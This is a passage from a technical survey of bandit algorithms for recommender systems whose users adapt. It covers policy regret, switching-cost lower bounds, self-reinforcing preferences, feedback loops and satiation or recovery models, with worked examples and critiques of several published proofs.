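Batching works when the user has a short memory, because a user who is repeatedly shown y soon reacts as if they had seen only y. This never happens with a lifelong memory, because m is then about as large as T and a batch longer than m would take up the whole run. For the user put off by the first recommendation, every item has a loss of 1 in every later batch, however long the batches are.

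Even with a memory of only a few months, the guarantee is of little use for one person. With ten items, the better of the two bounds is smaller than T only when T is more than about 370 times m. Suppose the effect of a recommendation fades by 5% a day and stops mattering once 1% of it is left. That takes 90 days, so the bound guarantees nothing for a single user until about 90 years have passed. Actual performance may be much better than this upper bound.

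### The lower bound from switching costs

No algorithm can improve much on the T^(2/3) rate in general. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves this for a simple kind of reaction, which is a special case of memory 1. Each item's own loss doesn't depend on past recommendations, but the user adds a loss of 1 whenever the item differs from the previous one. Regret must then be at least of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

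Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave the basic idea in an earlier construction with two arms. The loss of the first arm follows a random walk with steps of about size 1, and the loss of the second follows the same walk, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A player who stays on one arm sees only the walk, so learning about the shift requires switching. The walk also takes a random step at each switch, and detecting a shift of T^(−1/3) through noise of size 1 takes about T^(2/3) switches, each of which adds 1 to the player's loss. A player who switches less often can't find the better arm and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to T^(2/3).

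An ordinary random walk wanders far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding a random step to the loss of an earlier round, not always the previous one, to get each round's loss. They find the earlier round by writing the current round's number in binary and turning its last 1 into a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Each loss is then a sum of at most about log₂ T random steps, which keeps it in range, and each switch still reveals little.

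Their result also implies the batches are needed. Any algorithm that guarantees external regret of order √T, as EXP3 does, can be forced to switch almost T times. A user who merely dislikes change can therefore cause nearly linear policy regret for ordinary EXP3.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since established the exact regret rate for K items and T rounds with switching costs, which is the smaller of T and K^(1/3)T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K). Simple batching exceeds this rate by the logarithmic factor, which is about 5 for ten items and a million rounds if constants are ignored. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within each batch and gives the most weight to observations next to a switch. This makes sense when a switch has a fixed cost and doesn't otherwise affect the user's opinion of any item. If the user's opinion depends on the last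 few items shown, observations just after a switch are the least reliable, and the batch method for known m discards them.

Seeing more of the user's responses doesn't always help either. The following table gives the best possible rates of policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of items.

| What the loss depends on | Recommender sees the loss of the shown item | Recommender sees the loss of every item |
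|---|---|---|
| Current item | √T | √T |
| Current item, plus a fixed cost for any change | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Current item and the last m items | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Entire history | T | T |

Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove the T^(2/3) lower bound in the third row even when m = 1 and the recommender sees every loss. In their construction, the user's loss in each round is the previous item's loss plus a penalty for switching. Seeing every item's loss in the current round then gives no new information about which item is better, because all of them include the same delayed loss.

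These worst cases depend on losses that drift over time. If each item's own losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues get regret close to √T despite the switching cost, with only about log log T switches. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves policy regret of order √T when the other player's reaction follows one fixed, smooth rule based on the learner's last m policies. The algorithm keeps the same policy for longer and longer stretches, so memory adds only a term of order m log T. The paper also covers memory that never ends but fades geometrically. Assuming that users react in a particular way can therefore give much better guarantees than protecting against every user with a short memory.

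### When low external regret rules out low policy regret

Policy regret might look like a stricter version of external regret, so that an algorithm with little of one would also have little of the other. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that the two can conflict. In the simplest form of their example there are two items, which could be a familiar series and an occasional treat. The user's reward depends on the last two items as well as the current one:

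- After two episodes of the series, another episode earns 1/2 and the treat earns 1.
- After any other pair of items, everything earns 0.

Always showing the series earns 1/2 per round. A treat earns 1, but the next two rounds then earn nothing, so the three rounds earn 1 in total instead of 1.5. Showing only the series is therefore the best plan. But in every round of that plan, the treat would have earned 1/2 more, so external regret is about T/2.

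No sequence of recommendations keeps both external regret and policy regret low. A recommender with low external regret must rarely show a third episode in a row. It can then earn rewards only from treats, at most once every three rounds, so its policy regret is at least about T/6. The paper's proof gives the total reward of such a recommender as close to zero, which is too low, because repeating two episodes followed by a treat earns 1/3 per round with no external regret. The theorem still holds despite this error.

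The same paper finds no such conflict when both sides use stable learning algorithms to maximize their own rewards. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m actions has little effect on its next choice. EXP3 is stable, and two players who use it have external and policy regret of order √T for a fixed m. The policy regret in this theorem replaces only the last m actions and leaves the earlier history as it was. A user whose tastes shift a little with each recommendation might seem stable, but if those tastes end up far from where they started, the comparison leaves out most of the change.

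Low external regret can also be the wrong goal in a game with two self-interested players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a repeated version in which players who minimize external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 per round. If both cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move, they get 0.6. Their external regret still grows linearly, because defecting in any single round would have earned more if the other player had not retaliated.

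Their own version of policy regret allows the competing strategy to react and to change over time. In general, this regret can be kept sublinear only if the competing strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponent have imperfect memory. An early move can still affect play long after both players have forgotten it, because each reacts to the other's reactions.

### Why tracking changes is not enough

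A natural reply to all this is that bandit algorithms for changing preferences already exist. If a user gets bored or loses interest, the algorithm notices and adapts. Researchers usually judge these methods by dynamic regret, which compares the recommender with the best item in each round:

Dynamic regret = E[Σ (f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min_y f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y))]

Algorithms commonly keep regret low by using only recent data or giving old data less weight. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue in *PEARL* that these methods discard too much information. Someone who starts to prefer longer answers from a chatbot still cares as much as before about accuracy.

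PEARL uses a neural network to predict the user's reward for each item. It adds an exploration bonus to each prediction and shows the item with the highest total. The bonus is larger when recent predictions for this user have been poor. If the actual reward is further from the prediction than usual, PEARL raises its uncertainty estimate for items with features similar to those of the item just shown, and leaves its estimates for other features unchanged.

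Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they simulated a change in preferences by reversing some users' ratings, so that the best response became the worst. When half of the users had their ratings reversed, PEARL's average reward was 4 points higher (out of 100) than that of an algorithm that kept learning but never explored. Without any reversals, the two did about equally well.

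This is good evidence that PEARL can recover from a change. But the experimenters decided which users would change and when, and they applied the same flips regardless of what each algorithm recommended. An algorithm could score better by reacting quickly to a flip, but it had no way to prevent one.

Dynamic regret has the same limitation, because it compares each recommendation with the best item given the recommender's own history. For the user put off by the first recommendation, all items are equally bad from then on, so dynamic regret is zero. In the example of the series and the treat, dynamic regret ranks the plans in the wrong order. Showing only treats earns nothing after the first few rounds, but it has almost no dynamic regret because no other item would have earned anything after that history either. Always showing the series earns the most, yet its dynamic regret is about T/2.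 A recommender that always picked the item with the highest immediate reward would offer a treat after every two episodes and earn at most 1/3 per round on average.

The guarantees for tracking also treat the amount of change as given. The bound for PEARL adds a recovery cost for each shift in preferences, and the general bound for drifting rewards grows with a budget V for the total change. Every algorithm faces the same V when drift is exogenous, but when preferences adapt, V depends on what the recommender shows, and exploring after one shift may cause the next. A recommender that keeps changing its users' preferences then has a larger V, and so a looser bound, than one that leaves them alone. Tracking is enough when the drift is exogenous, and the same restriction applies to the dueling-bandit methods for drifting preferences described in a later section.

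## Self-reinforcing preferences and the cost of early mistakes

When preferences reinforce themselves, each click on an item makes later clicks on it more likely. An early mistake then loses more than one click, because it also changes how later users respond. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2019) works out how large this loss can get and how a recommender can limit it.

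### Users who follow past rewards

In their model, a new user arrives in each round, and the recommender shows one item without knowing what this user likes. The user prefers item a with probability

(S_a + θ_a)^α / Σ_b (S_b + θ_b)^α

Here S_a is the total reward from item a so far, θ_a is the item's initial popularity, and α is the strength of the reinforcement. When item a is shown, a user who prefers it clicks with probability μ_a, and other users never click. The best item is the one with the highest μ_a.

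Suppose α = 1 and two items both start with weight 1. When shown the item they prefer, users click with probability 0.5 if it is the better item and 0.3 if it is the worse one. If the worse item earns the first ten rewards, the weights are 11 and 1, so the next user prefers the better item with probability 1/12. The better item now gets a click about 4% of the time it is shown, and the worse one 27.5% of the time. A recommender that then shows only the better item needs about 84 rounds on average to get ten clicks and even out the weights. Without the worse item's ten early rewards, those ten clicks would have taken about 26 rounds.

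In this model, each user comes once, with fixed preferences, and the rewards change who comes next, as when a news site with liberal articles attracts more liberal readers. Economists call this a positive externality. The same formula could describe one returning user who grows fonder of whatever they have enjoyed, as the familiarity effects described earlier suggest, and the regret bounds would still hold because the proofs use only the formula. But the model describes a single user less accurately. A recommender can get to know a returning user, and one user provides far fewer rounds than a whole population. The model also doesn't account for forgetting, because S_a never falls.

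The value of α determines whether an early lead grows. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urn models, in which the color of the next ball depends on the colors already in the urn. Suppose users choose freely between two equally good items, and one leads by 11 clicks to 1, a share of 92%. With α = 1/2, the leader gets only 77% of the next choices, so its share falls toward 50%. With α = 2, it gets 99%, and eventually one item receives every click. With α = 1, its expected share stays at 92%. But if one item is better, its share tends to 100% even at α = 1, although the other item keeps gaining clicks.

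### How UCB locks out the best item

Shah and colleagues measure regret against an oracle that always shows the best item and receives the users this attracts. This is policy regret, because the oracle's history comes from its own choices rather than the learner's. Ordinary UCB can do very badly by this standard.

1. The first few users who see the better item happen not to prefer it, so its average reward is 0. Meanwhile the worse item gets some clicks.
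2. UCB returns to the better item only when its exploration bonus is large enough to make up for that average. After k showings the bonus is proportional to √(log t / k) in round t, so the wait grows exponentially with k. If the worse item earns 0.3 clicks per showing, an item with no clicks in 200 showings has to wait until about round 8,000. After 300 showings it has to wait until about round 730,000.
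3. The worse item keeps earning rewards during the wait. It has about 2,400 by round 8,000 and 220,000 by round 730,000. With α = 1, the chance that the next user prefers the better item is then about 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 220,000.
4. These chances shrink so fast that their sum over infinitely many attempts is finite. There is therefore a positive probability that every attempt fails.

Shah and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, there is a positive probability that the best item never earns a reward under UCB. Even a small probability of this makes expected regret linear. The theorem doesn't establish how large the probability is, but if it were 5%, with a gap of 0.2 between the items, UCB would lose about 10,000 clicks on average over a million users from these cases alone. With more than two items, the worst one can be the only one that ever gets a click.

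In an ordinary bandit, 200 failures in a row for an item with a click probability of 0.5 would be practically impossible. Here, UCB's estimated click rate of zero is close to the item's true rate among the users who now arrive, but it is a poor guide to the rate among the users the item would attract if the recommender kept showing it.

### Why random exploration also falls short

UCB explores too little. A recommender can explore more by showing items at random for a while and then committing to the one with the most rewards, but rewards still reinforce themselves during the random phase. At α = 1, the probability that the best item has no rewards after τ random rounds falls only as a power of τ. The recommender therefore has to explore for a long time to make this outcome unlikely, and it loses clicks with every additional random round. Shah and colleagues show that the regret of this strategy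 at α = 1 is at least of order T^0.375 when the click probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 and both items start with weight 1.

For α above 1, the policy has linear regret however long it explores, because the whole population can come to prefer one item while the recommender is still choosing at random.

### Balanced Exploration

Shah and colleagues propose Balanced Exploration, an algorithm that shows whichever item has the least accrued reward until every item has earned n rewards, where n is slightly more than log T. It then commits to the item that needed the fewest showings.

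Since the items' rewards stay nearly equal, no group of users becomes dominant before the recommender has enough evidence. For a million users, n, the number of rewards each item must reach, could be about 36. With two items and equal starting weights, about half of the users prefer each item during exploration, so the better item needs about 145 showings to reach 36 rewards and the worse one needs about 242. UCB would shift its showings toward the item with more clicks, while Balanced Exploration shows the weaker item more often so that its rewards can catch up.

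A second version drops an item as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. It measures that evidence by dividing each click by the probability that the user preferred the item, which requires knowing α and the starting weights. The table gives the regret rates that Shah and colleagues report, where μ* and θ* are the best item's click probability and starting weight, and μ_b is the second-best item's click probability.

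| | 0 < α < 1 | α = 1 | α > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | T^(1−α) log^α T | log² T | log^α T |
| UCB | T | T | T |
| Random exploration, then commitment | at least T^(1−α) log^(α/(1−α)) T | at least T^(μ_b/(μ_b + θ*μ*)) | T |
| Balanced Exploration, up to a slowly growing factor | T^(1−α) log^α T | log² T | log^α T |
| Balanced Exploration with elimination | T^(1−α) log^α T | log² T | log^α T |

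The log² T loss at α = 1 has one more factor of log T than the loss in an ordinary bandit. To find the best item reliably, any algorithm has to let the worse item collect about log T rewards. Suppose the recommender then shows only the best item. After t more rounds this item has about μ*t rewards, so the next user still prefers the worse item with probability about log T / (μ*t). Each such user reduces expected clicks by μ*, so the expected loss in that round is about log T / t. Adding this up over T rounds gives log T × log T, which is about 190 for a million users, ignoring constants. With α = 1/2, users who prefer the worse item become rare much more slowly, and the corresponding figure is about 3,700.

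The lower bound for α above 1 seems to be wrong. If both items have n rewards when Balanced Exploration commits, the remaining losses add up to order n, not n^α, because the best item already has a large following. The appendix also gives order n here. The algorithm's regret is then of order log T, apart from the slowly growing factor, which is below the stated lower bound. The proof of that bound appears to leave out the rewards the best item has already earned.

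In simulations with α = 1 and up to 30,000 users, random exploration did about as badly as UCB. Balanced Exploration performed well without careful tuning. The version with elimination has the better guarantee but was sensitive to its confidence margins. It worked much better with margins one twentieth as wide as the theory requires.

### Paying users to try an item

On many platforms the user makes the choice, and the platform can only make an item more attractive. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models this case. Users pick item a with probability p_a, from the formula above, and the platform can pay them to choose one particular item. A payment with impact G raises that item's probability to (p_a + G) / (1 + G) and divides every other item's probability by 1 + G. With G = 1.5, a probability of 1/12 (about 8%) rises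 to about 63%.

Their main policy starts like Balanced Exploration. The platform pays users to choose whichever item has earned the least reward, until every item has at least q log T rewards, where q is a tuning parameter. It then pays users to choose the item with the highest average reward until that item accounts for at least half of all rewards. After that, it stops paying and relies on self-reinforcing preferences to keep users choosing the item. A variant called UCB-List needs no tuning. It keeps a list of the items that could still be best and pays users to choose the least-chosen item on the list until only one remains.

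Zhou and colleagues prove that regret and total payment are both of order log T if α is above 1 and G stays above 1 while the platform is paying. They need α above 1 because one item then ends up with all the choices, so the platform can stop paying. In one simulation with α = 1.5, the worse item started with weight 100 and the better one with weight 1, so at first only about one user in a thousand would have chosen the better item without payment. Regret grew linearly when the platform paid nothing or paid only during exploration, and like log T under the full policy.

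Zhou and colleagues measure regret against an oracle that can pay without limit and gets every user to choose the best item from the first round, so their regret is not directly comparable with that of Shah and colleagues. The condition on G is also demanding, because a fixed payment has to keep the same relative effect even as the items' accumulated rewards grow. A small discount may do little against thousands of good reviews. When Zhou and colleagues made G or α small enough in simulations, regret no longer looked sublinear.

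The proof also has a gap. It bounds the chance that a worse item overtakes the best one after payments stop, but this bound shrinks more slowly than 1/T, and such a reversal would reduce the total reward by an amount proportional to T. A sharper bound probably exists, since the best item also earns rewards faster when the items start even.

A platform may have to encourage exploration even when preferences are fixed. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies users who each make a short series of choices and explore for their own benefit. Together they still explore too little, and regret typically grows linearly.

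### When one user's interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model one user whose interest in an item changes each time the recommender shows it. In the simplest case, interest x follows the rule

x ← x + kx + b

Suppose each showing of an item changes a user's interest x by kx + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k no matter how often the item appears. The rule behind Google's ad-blindness curves has this form, with k = −λ. If k is above 0, any distance from −b/k grows exponentially. With k = 0.01, the distance doubles about every 70 showings, so a user who starts slightly above −b/k becomes extremely interested and one who starts slightly below it comes to loathe the item. If k is below −2, interest swings above and below −b/k by growing amounts.

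Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of runaway interest when chance also affects how interest changes. Under strong degeneracy, interest moves away from its starting point and never comes back. This happens if the steps have a limited size and, once interest is high or low enough, it moves further out by at least some fixed amount on average. Under weak degeneracy, interest only has to exceed any given limit at some point. This happens if interest above some threshold can rise and interest below it can fall. That condition is too weak to identify a feedback loop, because it also holds for a user whose interest always returns to the same level with normally distributed fluctuations. Some fluctuation will eventually exceed any limit.

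In one simulation, a user saw five items out of 100 in each round, and every click or missed click changed the user's interest in that item by a small, item-specific amount. A recommender that knew the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling (which picks items at random in proportion to how likely they are to be best). Showing items at random led to the slowest drift but didn't stop it. Only limiting how often each item appears can stop the drift, and over an unlimited time this requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

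UCB did fairly well here because it tries every new item before repeating old ones. Jiang and colleagues also define failure differently from Shah and colleagues, whose goal is a population that ends up wanting only the best item. Balanced Exploration deliberately produces such a population. Jiang and colleagues would call it degeneration if one user's preferences converged in the same way, even if the user loved the item.

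### Amplification through similar items

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the recommender learns nothing about one thriller from the user's response to another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that real recommenders depend on similarities between items. Their recommender, like those in the models of Curmei and colleagues, represents users and items as lists of features. It gives an item with features x the score u·x, where u is its estimate of the user's tastes, and shows items with high scores more often. After each response, it adjusts u to predict the user's clicks better.

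The user is assumed to like an item slightly more than predicted if its score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative. This deviation is largest for moderate scores and fades for very high or low ones.

The average update then has the form

u ← u + Σ c_x (u·x) x

where every c_x is positive. The added term always points partly in the direction of u, because its product with u is Σ c_x (u·x)², which is positive if the items vary in every feature. So u gets longer at every step. The only resting point is u = 0, where the recommender has no idea what the user likes, and any other starting point moves away from it. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero.

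This result follows mostly from the assumption about the user. However extreme the recommender's estimate becomes, the user's taste is by definition a little more extreme, so the estimate can never reach it. The theorem shows what happens if users react this way, but gives no evidence that they do. Facebook (2021) includes this condition in its own summary, which says that preferences can be amplified "for certain user behaviors". Even then, if the updates shrink fast enough, u can keep getting longer but approach a finite limit. In simulations, smaller updates did reduce the amplification.

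Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated a small group of problematic items. A user who initially leaned toward these items saw more and more of them, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalog. Borderline items helped the recommender find the problematic items.

They then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations with users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size got the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result suggests the recommender had been showing these users more borderline videos than was good for engagement. It doesn't show that their tastes had been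 amplified, because the two groups never chose from the same videos afterward.

### When showing one item changes the others

In *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025), each time the recommender shows item i, the loss of every item j changes by a fixed amount A_ij. Showing a horror film can raise the loss of other horror films, for example, and showing a comedy can lower it again. The recommender does not know these amounts. Its benchmark is the best sequence of items rather than the best single item.

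The model requires the matrix A to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. The total loss therefore depends only on how often each item appears, not on the order. The requirement also rules out self-reinforcement, because showing an item can never make that item more attractive.

Early mistakes can still add large losses. In a two-item example from Sato and Ito, one wrong choice in the first round adds about T/4 to the total loss, even if every later choice is right. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret, as with the user put off by the first recommendation. Losses in this model can grow by up to 1 per round, so total regret can reach order T², and linear regret is comparatively good.

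In another example, the standard confidence-bound algorithm does much worse, with regret of at least order T²/log² T. Showing the better item in this example raises the losses of both items by 1. The algorithm observes only the item it shows, so its estimate for the other item doesn't include any increase in loss since that item last appeared. It therefore keeps returning to that item, and each return makes the item worse.

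Sato and Ito address this by using only the latest observed loss of each item instead of averaging old observations. Their algorithm subtracts 1 from that loss for every round since it was observed, then shows the item with the lowest result. An item that has not been shown for a long time therefore gets another chance, in case its loss has fallen. For K items, this reduces regret to order KT log T, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible growth in T.

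## Satisfaction, fatigue and recovery as a hidden state

A recommender can often do better by mixing items than by always recommending the same one. It might follow a tempting item with one that restores the user's goodwill, or hold back a song until the user wants to hear it again. Most models of such users define regret against the best sequence of items, because the best single item is too weak a benchmark. They keep the problem manageable by assuming that the user's history affects future clicks only through a few numbers, called the state. The recommender usually can't observe the state and has to infer it from clicks.

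### One state for the whole service

In the model of Khosravi and colleagues, the state q is a single number between 0 and 1 that stands for the user's overall willingness to click. It starts at 1. Each item i has an immediate appeal r_i, the probability that a fully satisfied user clicks on it. It also has a long-run effect b_i, the level that the state would approach if the recommender showed the item forever. The recommender knows neither number. When it shows item i in round t, the user clicks with probability q_t r_i, and the state becomes

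q_(t+1) = (1 − λ)q_t + λb_i

This is the update rule behind Google's ad-blindness curves, with λ as the speed of change. Clickbait has a high r and a low b. Unlike the menu model, this model can describe a user who loses trust in the whole service, because q multiplies the appeal of every item. However, it can't describe a listener who is tired of one song and still enjoys the others.

Regret here is the expected clicks from the best sequence, planned with full knowledge of every r and b, minus the recommender's expected clicks. This is a form of policy regret that compares the recommender with every possible sequence.

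### How external regret leads to the worst plan

Suppose λ = 1, so the state always equals the long-run effect of the previous item. Item A has r = 1 and b = 0.2, and item B has r = 0.3 and b = 1.

| Plan | Clicks per round | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Alternate A and B | 0.53 | 0.07 |

If the recommender always shows A, the state stays at 0.2 after the first round, and A gets 0.2 clicks per round. Always showing B keeps the state at 1 and gets 0.3 clicks per round. If the recommender alternates the two, it always shows A to a fully satisfied user and gets a click every time, but it shows B right after A and gets only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 clicks. The average is 0.53 clicks per round.

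External regret compares items while holding the recommender's history, and therefore the state, fixed. In state q, A earns q and B earns 0.3q, so A is the better item on every history. Each showing of B adds 0.7q to external regret, and this amount is at least 0.14 because q never falls below 0.2. An algorithm with sublinear external regret must therefore show A in nearly every round, and its clicks fall to about 0.2 per round, the lowest of the three plans. Low policy regret against the best single item guarantees only the 0.3 clicks per round that B earns when it is shown every round.

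Khosravi and colleagues use a similar pair of items to prove that any algorithm with sublinear external regret can have linear regret against the best sequence. One item has r = 1/2 and b = 1, and the other has r just under 3/4 and b just over 1/2. The second has more immediate appeal, so an algorithm with low external regret chooses it in almost every round and earns about 3/8 per round. Alternating between the items earns slightly more than 1/2 per round, so the regret is about T/8. The printed proof gives about T/4 because it mixes rewards per round with rewards per pair of rounds, but the regret is still linear. In their simulations with two items and λ below 1, three standard algorithms also had linear regret.

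Alternation yields less reward when the state changes slowly, because the user is no longer fully satisfied every time A is shown. For items A and B with a small λ and a long horizon, the best steady mix shows A about 41% of the time and yields an average reward of about 0.39 per round. Near the end of the horizon, the best sequence switches to A alone, because any later loss of satisfaction doesn't count toward the total. That switch is unsuitable for a platform that hopes to keep its users after round T.

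### Separating appeal from long-run effect

A low click rate can mean that an item is unappealing or that the user is already dissatisfied. Khosravi and colleagues separate the two by showing one item repeatedly, which brings the state close to that item's b, whatever its starting value. With λ = 0.05, 45 showings remove about 90% of the initial distance to b.

They first assume that the recommender knows a replenishing item, one whose b is close to 1. The algorithm then works as follows.

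1. Show the replenishing item until the state is close to 1.
2. Show item i once. The probability of a click is now close to r_i. Repeat both steps many times and average the results.
3. Show item i until the state is close to b_i, then keep showing it to estimate the product r_i b_i.
4. Divide this product by the estimate of r_i to get b_i.
5. After doing this for every item, compute the best sequence from the estimates and follow it for the remaining rounds.

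Some item can always be treated as the replenishing item, because multiplying every r by a constant and dividing every b and the starting state by the same constant leaves all click probabilities unchanged. If the recommender doesn't know which item that is, it picks a random item each time it performs step 1. Its estimates of r_i are then too low by a common factor and its estimates of b_i too high by the same factor, so their products are correct.

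Step 2 takes up most of the exploration time because the state must be restored before every useful observation. With ten items, a million rounds and λ = 0.05, the paper's settings require about 340 observations per item, each after about 90 rounds spent restoring the state. Exploration therefore takes about 310,000 rounds, far more than most individual users would provide.

The recommender needs about K log T / ε² observations to estimate every r and b to within ε, and errors of that size then reduce the reward by about ε per round. Choosing ε to balance the loss during estimation against the loss afterwards gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms and a factor of (log λ / log(1 − λ))^(1/3). This factor is about 4 at λ = 0.05 and 19 at λ = 0.001.

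Step 4 of the proof is weak when users almost never click on item i, because the recommender then divides one tiny estimate by another and the result is mostly noise. Such an item may still be worth showing for its effect on the state. The paper's error bound for b_i does not depend on r_i, so it can't be right for these items. Showing a popular item straight after a long run of item i would give a more reliable estimate of b_i, and the T^(2/3) rate would probably still hold with that change.

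Khosravi and colleagues carry out step 5 by dynamic programming, which builds the plan round by round. The program keeps a list of pairs, each containing the click total so far and the current state. It extends every pair with every item, rounds off the click totals, and discards any pair that another matches or beats in both clicks and state. This avoids checking all K^T sequences, but with rounding as fine as the regret bound assumes, the running time is still of order KT³. For ten items and a million rounds that is 10^19 steps, so a real system would have to plan more coarsely or over shorter periods.

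### Slow, fast and unknown rates of change

If λ is far below 1/T, the state hardly moves during the run and the recommender can ignore it. Khosravi and colleagues use EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3 whose guarantee holds with high probability. Its regret is of order √(KT log K), plus at most a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)^T of the best sequence's reward. At λ = 1/T this fraction is about 63%, so the bound guarantees only about 37% of the best reward, not the 63% stated in the paper. It is not known whether sublinear regret is possible at this speed, when preferences take about the whole run to change.

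At λ = 1 the best plan either repeats one item or alternates between two, so the recommender can treat each pair as a single arm of an ordinary bandit. It tests each pair in long stretches and drops pairs that fall behind. The stretches are long because each switch between pairs produces a round that belongs to neither. This method gives regret of order K√T up to logarithmic factors, and it also works when λ is within about 1/√T of 1.

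These methods assume that the platform knows λ, for instance from long experiments like Google's. EXP3.P needs only to know that λ is small. A recommender can also estimate λ from clicks on two items, i and j. It measures three click rates for item i:

- x, after a long run of item j
- y, after a long run of item i
- z, after alternating the two items for a long time

Then λ = (x + y − 2z) / (y − z). For items A and B with λ = 0.5, the click rates of A are x = 1, y = 0.2 and z ≈ 0.73, and the formula gives 0.5. If the two items have the same long-run effect, all three rates are equal and the formula becomes 0/0.

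The paper is inconsistent about when its guarantee for unknown λ holds. With K items and T rounds, the difficult values of λ run from about 1/T to (K/T)^(1/3). For ten items and a million rounds, the upper end is about 2%, so the range includes a user whose goodwill moves by 1% of the distance with each recommendation. The main text claims sublinear regret in this range if two items have clearly different long-run effects, but the theorem in the appendix covers the range only when the effects barely differ.

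Khosravi and colleagues also allow random errors in how the state affects clicks. These errors add a term of order σT to regret, where σ is their typical size and T is the horizon. Regret is then linear in T unless σ shrinks as T grows.

### When each item has its own history

A listener who is bored with one song may still enjoy everything else. A model needs a separate history for each item to describe this. The table compares the main models, leaving out logarithmic factors. K is the number of items and m is the length of the user's memory in rounds.

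| Model | What changes an item's reward | Does it recover with rest? | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotting | Each showing can lower it | No | Best sequence | √(KT) |
| Rising | Each showing can raise it | No, gains are permanent | Best single item, which is also the best sequence | Linear in the worst case |
| Recharging | Time since the last showing | Yes | Best sequence, or an efficient approximation | Sublinear against an approximation |
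| Rebounding | Satiation, which builds up and fades | Yes, gradually | Best plan for each block of w rounds | K^(1/2)T^(2/3) |
| Last-switch-dependent | Length of the current run or break | Yes, but not always steadily | Best sequence | KT^(3/4) |
| Tallying | Number of showings in the last m rounds | Yes, within m rounds | Best sequence | mK√T |

### Permanent wear and permanent growth

*Rotting Bandits* (2017) assumes that an item's mean reward never rises as the recommender shows it more often. A recommender that knew all the mean rewards would therefore do best by greedily showing the item with the highest current one. Over T rounds, this collects the T largest mean rewards across all items and showings, so no other policy does better.

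Greedy choice requires no planning, so the recommender only has to notice when an item has worn out. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) shows that regret grows as in an ordinary stochastic bandit if each showing lowers an item's reward by at most L. Some loss is unavoidable even without noise, because the recommender discovers a sudden drop only by showing the item. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) cites a lower bound of order KL on this loss, where K is the number of items. That paper also connects wear with exogenous drift by using a graph to specify which items change when the recommender shows a given item. If every showing affects every item, rewards change with time regardless of which items are shown, as they do under exogenous drift.

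Rising rewards are much harder to learn. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) explains that the best plan is to show one item throughout, because showing an item never lowers its expected reward. The best item is the one with the highest average reward when shown for all T rounds, but its early rewards may be low.

For example, suppose a familiar series always earns 0.5, while documentaries start at 0 and gain 2/T with each showing. In one version, documentaries keep improving until they earn 1. In the other, they stop improving at 0.25. The recommender can't distinguish the versions until it has shown T/8 documentaries. If it shows fewer than that, it loses at least T/4 in the first version. If it shows at least that many, it loses at least 3T/64 in the second. Regret therefore grows linearly with T in one of the versions, even though there is no noise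 and growth never speeds up.

Both *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) and *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) simulate a case in which the better of two items becomes apparent only after a number of showings proportional to T. Two algorithms built for drifting rewards responded to the change, but only after incurring high regret. Others had linear regret, either because they never discarded old data or because choosing how much to discard would have required knowing the reward curves.

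Learning is possible when the best item outperforms the others early on. In general, the best achievable guarantee may be only a fraction of the best plan's reward. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) gives fractions that depend on how strongly reward growth slows. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), the exact conditions for sublinear regret are still unknown.

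### Recovery after a break

A listener who has tired of a song may enjoy it again after a week. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), an item's reward depends on the time since the recommender last showed it. *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs* (2019) assumes that each item returns to its normal reward after a fixed number of rounds. Any rule that chooses items using only these waiting times eventually repeats the same sequence of items, because the waiting times have only finitely many combinations.

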